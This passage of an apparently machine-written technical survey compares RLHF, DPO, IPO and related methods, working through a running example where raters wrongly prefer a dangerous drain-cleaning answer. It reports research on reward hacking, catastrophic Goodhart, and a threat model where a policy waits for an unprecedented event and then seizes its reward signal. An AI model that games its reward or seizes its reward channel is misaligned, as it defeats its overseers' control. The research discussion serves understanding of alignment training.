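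In the drain example, with comparison responses drawn from the reference model, the win rates are 0.37 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.78 for C. At β = 1, the best policy under IPO gives A and B 43% each and C 13%. Much of the difference from DPO arises because the win rates span a narrower range than the rewards, which a smaller β would offset. But no β would make the two policies identical, because the win rate rises more from A to B than from B to C, while the reward rises by the same amount each time.

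### When the reference model ranks a pair the wrong way

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition. Their starting point is the logarithm of the odds formula:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the best RLHF policy may still favour it because the reward term is too small to offset that preference. Yang and colleagues state a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the best RLHF policy favours the preferred response in every pair. Otherwise, they argue, DPO only improves on the reference model's ranking, so its loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response.

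The drain example does not meet this condition at β = 2. The reference log-odds of C over A are log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, and the reward adds 2/2 = 1, which gives −0.61. RLHF's best policy gives A 34.9%, B 46.1% and C 19.0%. It gives A a higher probability than C even though raters prefer C to A 88% of the time.

With true preference rates, DPO gives the same result even though the condition fails. Its loss on this pair is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is 2, so 2 × (log-odds + 1.61) = 2 and the log-odds are again −0.61.

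The theorem's result differs because its proof switches between two kinds of data. Yang and colleagues use the true preference rates to show that the condition is sufficient for equivalence, but they use a loss in which the preferred response always wins to show that it is necessary. Suppose DPO raises C until it is as probable as A. The loss on the labels that favour C falls from 0.127 to 0.039, but the average loss over all labels, including the 12% that favour A, rises from 0.365 to 0.423. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the policy favours. They attribute the divergence to their version of the loss, which always falls as the margin grows.

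That problem comes from hard labels, and it also affects pairs that meet the condition. At β = 1, the log-odds of B over A are −0.22 + 1 = 0.78, so this pair meets it. But if the dataset compares the two only once and B wins, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the margin forever. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing one person's choice with unanimous agreement, since only unanimity would justify infinite odds.

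Hard labels also don't separate DPO from RLHF in principle. The RLHF policy in the theorem uses the true reward, which no developer has. A reward model with unlimited flexibility, trained to convergence on the same hard labels, would also widen the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected responses without limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), citing earlier work by Azar and colleagues, reports that in practice learning a separate reward regularises the policy, and that without it DPO may end up always giving the same response.

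### What both methods inherit from the reference model

RLHF and DPO both follow the reference model because they share the same solution. Yang and colleagues agree that RLHF also favours the rejected response when the condition fails. They regard this as the intended trade-off between reward and divergence, which developers can adjust by changing β or improving the reward model. They object that DPO's loss curve does not show when this happens. That is a fair point about monitoring, but DPO has the same β, and developers can check its log-odds directly.

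The shared solution also keeps shifting the policy towards preferred responses, however well the reference model already matches the preferences. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that, under mild assumptions, if DPO or a related loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. They present this as a flaw in DPO and its relatives, but the RLHF formula does much the same, since it multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ however good they already are. If developers repeated the training with the same preferences and β = 1, using the trained drain policy as the new reference model, C would rise from 31.8% to 61.2% under either method.

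Yang and colleagues do identify a real difference in optimisation, though. DPO weights each label by how badly the implicit rewards predict it, so the label changes the model less as the margin grows. For C over A at β = 2, the weight on a label favouring C starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.04 by the time C is as probable as A. The weight never reaches zero, so more training would eventually make C more probable than A, but in practice training stops long before then. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest.

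### The constrained variant

Yang and colleagues' remedy is constrained preference optimisation, or CPO. It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for favouring the preferred response of each pair. With an approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with an extra amount subtracted from the margin:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The policy then has to favour the preferred response more strongly before the loss becomes small, especially if the reference model assigns a low probability to either response. Setting γ to zero recovers DPO.

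The CPO experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to realistic user requests. The length-controlled score corrects for the judges' bias towards long answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 14.2% | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 24.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
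| CPO | 25.2% | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO had the best scores of the ten methods tested. Its lead over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made the reference model worse by training it on rejected responses from part of the dataset, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. A different judge scored the answers, so these length-controlled win rates aren't comparable with those above.

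| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

This is good evidence that CPO works better than DPO with a bad reference model. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because none of the ten methods was RLHF with PPO. The researchers also tried a more direct fix, treating the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the rejected response. With the unspoiled reference model and the new judge, the fix scored 23.9% and CPO scored 34.0%, so most of CPO's advantage must come from something other than removing wrong rankings.

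Even with the unspoiled model, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed the condition at β = 0.1. The reward term added only 0.20 to the log-odds on average, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. An average of 0.20 implies a reward gap of 0.02, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means that raters choose the winner 50.5% of the time. Real preferences are presumably stronger, so the 45.5% may be too high. A 73% preference would add 10 to the log-odds, which is still small compared with the standard deviation. That spread partly reflects length, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses are usually longer, which can make them less probable regardless of their quality.

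### Flawed preferences reach both methods

Forcing the policy to agree with the raters helps only if the raters are right. In the drain example at β = 2, any γ above about 0.10 would make CPO rank C, the answer that produces toxic gas, above A. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CPO may amplify biases in the data, and note that every preference-learning method, including RLHF, shares this concern.

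If DPO and RLHF learn from the same comparisons with the same reference model and β, they have the same optimum, so neither favours any behaviour more than the other does. One can encourage a bad behaviour more than the other only if an assumption fails, for example because labels are noisy, responses are missing, networks are limited or training is incomplete. The raters' mistake about C affects both methods equally, raising the probability of the dangerous answer from 10% to 31.8% at β = 1. Had the raters recognised the danger and scored C one point below a refusal, both methods would have cut that probability to 2.3%.

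## What does the KL penalty prevent, and what does it let through?

The KL penalty limits how far a mistake in the reward can move the policy. The unit of divergence is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and β is the price of one nat in points of reward. At the optimum, every β points of extra reward multiply a response's odds against another by about 2.7, so halving β squares the effect of every gap in reward. In the drain example:

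| β | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.9% | 46.1% | 19.0% | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 1.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 33.2% | 61.2% | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 6.8% | 93.0% | 1.93 | 1.95 |

No value of β raises B, the answer most people would want, above about 47%. A large β keeps the policy close to the overcautious reference model, and a small one moves it towards C, because the raters scored C highest.

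GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two responses are equally likely when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in their log reference probabilities. C scores one point more than B and is a quarter as likely under the reference model, so it becomes more likely than B once β falls below 1/log 4, or about 0.72. Exactly optimised DPO has the same threshold, although DPO controls the divergence less reliably in practice.

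Developers sometimes adjust β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did to hold the divergence near a target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold, and notes that PPO already limits the size of each update.

### Which changes are expensive

RLHF normally uses $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as reverse KL. It averages over the policy's own responses, so a response that the policy has dropped adds nothing to the sum. Forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses instead. The two put very different prices on the same changes to the reference model in the drain example:

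| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| A falls from 50% to one in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| A new response rises from one in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 0.11 |

Under reverse KL, a policy can drop responses that made up half of the reference model's probability for a penalty of 0.69 nats. The penalty is larger if the policy often gives a response that the reference model almost never gives, and infinite if the reference model could never give it. This asymmetry suits RLHF, which is meant to remove unhelpful responses without teaching the policy to write high-scoring nonsense that the reference model would hardly ever produce.

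Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition doesn't carry over to penalties on a reward. It holds when a model is too inflexible to match its target, but a language model is very flexible, and the choice of penalty changes the target itself. With forward KL, the best policy is

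$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the drain example at β = 1, this gives A 22.5%, B 32.7% and C 44.8%. The two penalties have different scales, so equal values of β aren't equally strict, but switching to forward KL clearly doesn't remove the dangerous answer.

### The penalty as a Bayesian update

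Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, or chooses among any that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability given to a lower-scoring response reduces the average reward. They cite reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, story generation and code generation as signs of it.

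Bayesian inference multiplies each prior probability by how strongly the evidence supports it, then rescales the results. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. The prior odds of C against B are 1 to 4, and the reward favours C by 2.7 to 1, so the resulting odds are 0.68 to 1. Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice, so it raises the probability of C to 61.2%, the same figure as repeating the training at β = 1 with the trained policy as the new reference model.

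Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a real language model, so training approximates it with the nearest policy that optimisation can reach, a procedure statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states and traces the result to earlier work on control as inference.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this view separates choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. C's 31.8% is a case of choosing the wrong target. The update is correct but the evidence is false, so a better training algorithm would only reach the wrong target more reliably.

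They also argue that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental. They say that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL penalty, while generative distributional control, which matches a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

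### A charge that grows with the logarithm

The charge for a response grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Suppose there is a fourth response to the drain prompt with a reference probability of $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. If the policy gives it 10% of the time and scales the other responses down in proportion, the divergence is

$$0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{e^{-50}} + 0.9 \log 0.9 \approx 4.7 \text{ nats}$$

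If a fault in the reward model gives this response a score of 500, the average reward rises by about 50. The KL penalty is only 4.7 at β = 1, and even at β = 10 it is 47, slightly less than the gain in reward.

The best policy would raise the response's probability above 10% if the score were high enough. At β = 1, the probability would be 0.002% for a score of 40, 30% for a score of 50, and 99.99% for a score of 60. The penalty suppresses a fault almost completely while the score is below a threshold, which is higher for rarer responses, and hardly at all once the score is above it.

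A score of 500 would be far above any that Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model gave. But a much smaller faulty score can still have a large effect if the response is already fairly common. C starts at 10%, so a two-point lead over a refusal is enough to triple its probability, with a total KL divergence of 0.26 nats.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail when extreme scores are not rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $t$ grows. They prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target score, however high, and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, there is a policy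 whose average score beats the target and whose divergence from the reference model stays within the limit.

The proof raises the chance of a score above $t$ to $c/t$ for some constant $c$, which adds at least about $c$ points to the average. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost falls towards zero as $t$ increases. With an exponential tail, it grows in step with $t$, and the cost stays where it is. For $c = 10$:

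| Chance of a score above $t$ | $t$ | Points gained | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 10,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

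The results are more reassuring for light tails, where a limit on divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain in that score shrinks to zero as the limit tightens. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit.

Independence is a strict condition, though. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward that is right on average at every level of quality, but has random errors only for responses within one standard deviation of average quality. Nearly all of the very highest scores then come from these responses, when their errors are large and positive, so selecting for those scores never raises quality by more than one standard deviation.

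The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow without limit, in which case quality might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once the average reward is large, the policy can get more reward at the same divergence by making its exploits more severe and lowering the quality of its other responses.

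They then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

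Random samples are weak evidence about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched adversarially for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points of reward. Keeping only the top-scoring share of Llama's ordinary outputs would gain far more for the same divergence.

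This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It doesn't show that the penalty is enough. Other researchers have measured declines in true quality as training raises the learned reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked. A bounded reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it would distort tasks where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive no extra penalty for losses beyond the cap.

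### Staying close to an imitation of people

So far the reference model has been harmless except for its occasional C. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether staying close to a model that imitates trustworthy people makes a policy trustworthy.

They first observe that two distributions can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one diverges widely from the other. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time because it can't rule the action out, and so does the policy. The policy's divergence from the imitation is zero and the people's is 0.01, but the policy's divergence from the people is infinite.

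The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight for shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be extended with an instruction to start maximising reward once some unprecedented event occurs. The extended hypothesis fits the past data equally well because the event hasn't occurred yet. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, the imitator must give the extended version at least $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the original. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, over its entire remaining lifetime. This holds even if no human in the training data would act that way.

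More data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as more events happen, the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complex extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The argument matters most if near-maximal reward is dangerous in itself, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues assume this and cite earlier work in support. The imitator is also an idealisation, and they say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. However, they trained a policy with a penalty tied to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, and found that it exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

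They don't think another measure of distance would solve the problem, since total variation distance, for instance, does much worse. They propose changing the reference instead, to an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain. This would avoid the problem in theory, but nobody can yet build a practical version of it.

### Loss of variety

The penalty prevents complete collapse in a narrow sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the best policy. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion is effectively absent. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore count a policy as having kept its variety only if every high-reward response has a high probability. They find that under common settings, the best policy fails this test even with unlimited data and computing power.

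A weak KL penalty magnifies small differences in reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher, that response ends up more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other when the penalty coefficient β is 0.001, which researchers describe as a common value.

Another problem is that two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In mathematics training, where every correct answer typically gets a reward of 1, a correct but unusual solution that starts out 100 times rarer than the standard one stays 100 times rarer.

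GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely under the base model. In theory, the two numbers should keep their original ratio at the optimum, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the course of training must have contributed to the collapse.

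Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for good responses and adjusts every reward above it so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. Many runs with MARA produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a separate reward model, depending on the direction of the penalty, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard algorithms. It also gave more distinct answers than the standard algorithms did, but its answers were no more varied by a measure of difference in meaning.

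MARA relies on the reward to identify good responses. In the drain example, with the threshold at 1 and β = 1, it would give B and C a probability of 40.7% each, raising the probability of the dangerous answer from 31.8%.

Researchers disagree about how much the penalty contributes to the loss of variety. In the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalised objective as a whole, whichever algorithm optimises it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes probabilities proportional to reward. The two accounts are compatible, because the reward term concentrates the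 policy and the reference model determines which of several equally good answers survive.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference model's influence on different grounds. They want a model's answers to reflect how opinion is divided. Suppose β is 1 and raters prefer the first of two responses 60 to 40. If the reference model favours the second 99 to 1, the trained policy gives the first in only 1.5% of the cases where it gives either. In extreme cases, the minority or even the majority view disappears from the model's answers, which they call preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference odds were often this lopsided, possibly because the responses differed in length.

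One proposed solution replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unpredictability, so that the model's odds of giving one response over another exactly match the raters' odds of preferring it. This produced gibberish when applied directly. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is from one token to the next, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. A revised version keeps the KL penalty for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

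Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. Answers can reasonably mirror public opinion on a matter of taste. But on the drain question, exact matching would give C 66.5% of the time, because the low probability the reference model assigns to C would no longer affect the result.

### Entropy in place of a reference model

The bonus for unpredictability is the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)$, and it is already one half of the KL penalty:

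$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The other half of the KL penalty favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested training without it. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using an entropy bonus adjusted for length, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

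At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty works well, every model with the entropy bonus overoptimised, meaning its reward rose while its summaries got worse. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised with every bonus tested and never beat its starting point. The 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved more like the smallest one.

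Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of anything pulling the policy back toward the reference model. A KL penalty does this because it grows as the policy drifts. An entropy bonus grows as the policy spreads its probability over unusual text, so it rewards further drift. Consistent with this explanation, entropy tended to rise in the failed runs. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that training reduced entropy, prevented the failure in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The study covers one task with one run per setting, so the odd pattern across model sizes could be chance.

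The same paper shows that SimPO, which trains on fixed preference pairs, is a form of entropy regularisation with two practical additions. SimPO performs well without a reference model, so the reference model matters more when a policy learns from its own fresh samples than when a fixed dataset limits what it sees.

### The penalty in current training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF that guards against errors in the reward model. Developers usually apply the reward once, at the end of a response, and the penalty at each token.

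The case for the penalty is weaker in reasoning training, where a program often checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. No response can earn an enormous score by accident, and a penalty with a small β barely constrains the model. A model that answers correctly 10% of the time can become correct every time with a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0023, while the average reward rises by 0.9.

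Removing the penalty entirely still changes the optimum. With any positive β, the best policy keeps correct answers in roughly the proportions the reference model gave them. With β at zero, all policies that are always correct are equally good, including one that has lost all its other abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this risk of catastrophic forgetting as the drawback of dropping the penalty.

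Experiments have found that the KL penalty can either hurt or help training. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and found that, where training was stable, a lower β (a weaker penalty) gave higher accuracy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that removing the penalty from GRPO, a common algorithm for reasoning training, made errors increase during training when rewards were sparse. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest samples, so it stabilised the updates but did nothing to preserve the model's original behaviour.

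Some results about the penalty may really be results about faulty implementations. Developers can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the divergence from samples. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the two most common estimates are

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

For the drain policy at β = 1, $K_1$ is −0.84 for A, 0.16 for B and 1.16 for C, while $K_3$ is 0.48, 0.01 and 0.47. Both average 0.26, the true divergence. But training follows the gradient, the direction in which each sample pushes the policy, and a correct average doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. The result also depends on whether developers subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss:

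| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | Correct gradient; stable | Gradient averages zero; often unstable |
| $K_3$ | Wrong gradient; partial or total collapse | Wrong gradient; stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the gradients from different samples cancel out on average, which leaves noise and no penalty. The drain example suggests why training collapses with $K_3$ in the reward. A has become less likely than it was under the reference model, but $K_3$ still penalises it, which makes it even less likely. $K_3$ in the loss, the version that GRPO popularised, trains stably because its gradient matches that of a forward KL penalty on each token, so developers who use it apply a different penalty from the one they wrote down.

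The choice affects performance. Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.05, a Qwen model trained with $K_1$ in the reward outperformed one trained with $K_3$ in the loss by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

They also tested asynchronous training, which saves time by letting the policy learn from samples produced by its older versions. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but a β of 0.005 kept them stable with either of the two reliable versions of the penalty. Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty. Each reset also removes the penalty for all earlier drift, so over a long run the penalty doesn't limit how far the reward can move the policy from its starting point.

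## Why can direct preference training move away from the shared solution?

RLHF penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model on responses the policy generates during training. DPO generates no such responses and limits drift only through β and the reference probabilities in the loss on each recorded pair. This is enough to reach the shared solution if the labels reflect true preference rates, the pairs link every response and the model can represent the result. Preference datasets usually fail the first two conditions, and language models probably fail the third.

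### A push that never quite stops

The gradient of DPO's loss shows what training does to a pair. With $m$ for the margin, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between them. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but it never reaches zero. Only labels that favour the other response can counteract this increase, so if every label agrees, the margin grows without limit, though slowly. In a simple model under plain gradient descent, each further point of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

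Suppose the dataset for the drain prompt has one comparison for each pair of answers. The harmful answer C beat both the others, and the safe answer B beat the refusal A. DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening all three margins, so the probability of C approaches 100%. The value of β affects how far the probabilities must move to produce a given margin, but not the limits they approach.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry formula. Under that formula, a response that always wins needs an infinite lead in reward, which no finite β can offset. Small samples are often unanimous even though true preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. The researchers used DPO to train a toy policy on three responses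 with three consistent comparisons, like those in the drain dataset. At every β they tried, the policy converged to always giving the winner. The probability of a response that only loses tends to 0%. They expect this to be the more common problem in practice, because most responses appear in very few comparisons.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that β moves DPO's optimum between the reference model and the single best response, as developers expect, as long as no true preference is unanimous. They add that a dataset with one label per pair may not meet this condition. Developers can keep the margins finite by stopping training early or penalising large weights. But the algebra that links DPO to RLHF requires an unconstrained policy, and Hu and colleagues show that it no longer strictly holds under these constraints.

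Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF handles hard labels better because reward models underfit in practice, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect.

### A fixed target for the margin

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to keep β effective, uses average win rates as rewards, and these cannot exceed 1. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has moved the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$:

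$$h(y_1,y_2) = \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

DPO's margin is β times this quantity. With the win rate $w$ as the reward, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$h(y_1,y_2) = \frac{w(y_1) - w(y_2)}{\beta}$$

One way to find this policy is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The win rates are unknown, but the researchers prove that a single label can stand in for their difference, with 1 for a win by $y_1$ and 0 for a loss. One label is a poor estimate for one pair, but the errors cancel on average if both responses come independently from the same distribution. Each comparison then enters twice, once in each order:

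$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + h^2 = 2\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here $h$ is short for $h(y_w,y_l)$. The IPO loss is the squared distance between $h$ and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. If $h$ exceeds the target, the gradient reverses and training narrows the gap between the two responses.

Take a dataset in which B beat A once, with β = 1. The reference log-odds of B over A are −0.22 and the target adds 0.5, so training stops at 0.28. When the policy gives one of the two, it gives B 57% of the time, up from 44%, while DPO would head for 100%. With all three comparisons in the dataset, the results are:

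| Method | β | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 10 | 49.0% | 40.5% | 10.5% |
| IPO | 1 | 39.9% | 44.6% | 15.5% |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.6% | 12.4% | 87.0% |
| DPO | any | 0% | 0% | 100% |

IPO restores β's effect, but the developer still has to choose its value well. Chen and colleagues note that the target is added to the reference model's log-odds, so it must be large enough to reverse any wrong ranking there. For a dataset with only C and A, whose reference log-odds are −1.61, β would have to be below 0.31 for the policy to favour C. IPO's bounded preferences are still a reason to choose it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one version of its training method because DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term.

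### Only differences count

Another weakness of both DPO and IPO is that their losses depend only on the relative probabilities of responses, so they do not fix the total probability of the compared responses.

Suppose there is a fourth response to the drain prompt, D, which is a string of gibberish. It appears in no comparison, and the reference model gives it one time in a million. Start from the shared solution at β = 1, then shrink A, B and C to a tenth of their shares and give the rest to D:

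| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared solution | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | about 0% |
| After the shift | 2.15% | 4.67% | 3.18% | 90% |

The implicit rewards of A, B and C all fall by log 10, or 2.3 points, so the margins between them and DPO's loss stay the same. RLHF, by contrast, would sample D nine times out of ten, score it, and penalise a divergence of 12.1 nats instead of 0.26. D would need a score above 14 for the shift to improve RLHF's objective, whereas the best of the other responses scores 2.

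*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and suggests why the total tends to fall in practice. Before preference training, a model gives the example responses far more probability than it gives to meaningless text. Training can reduce that advantage through ordinary forgetting, and once the margins are wide, DPO has almost no gradient left to restore it.

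### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Several research groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and study which responses gain the lost probability. They call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

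Their simplest test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers. They first tuned three small models to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The figures below are averages over ten prompts, at the point where the preferred answer's probability had fallen furthest:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
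|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
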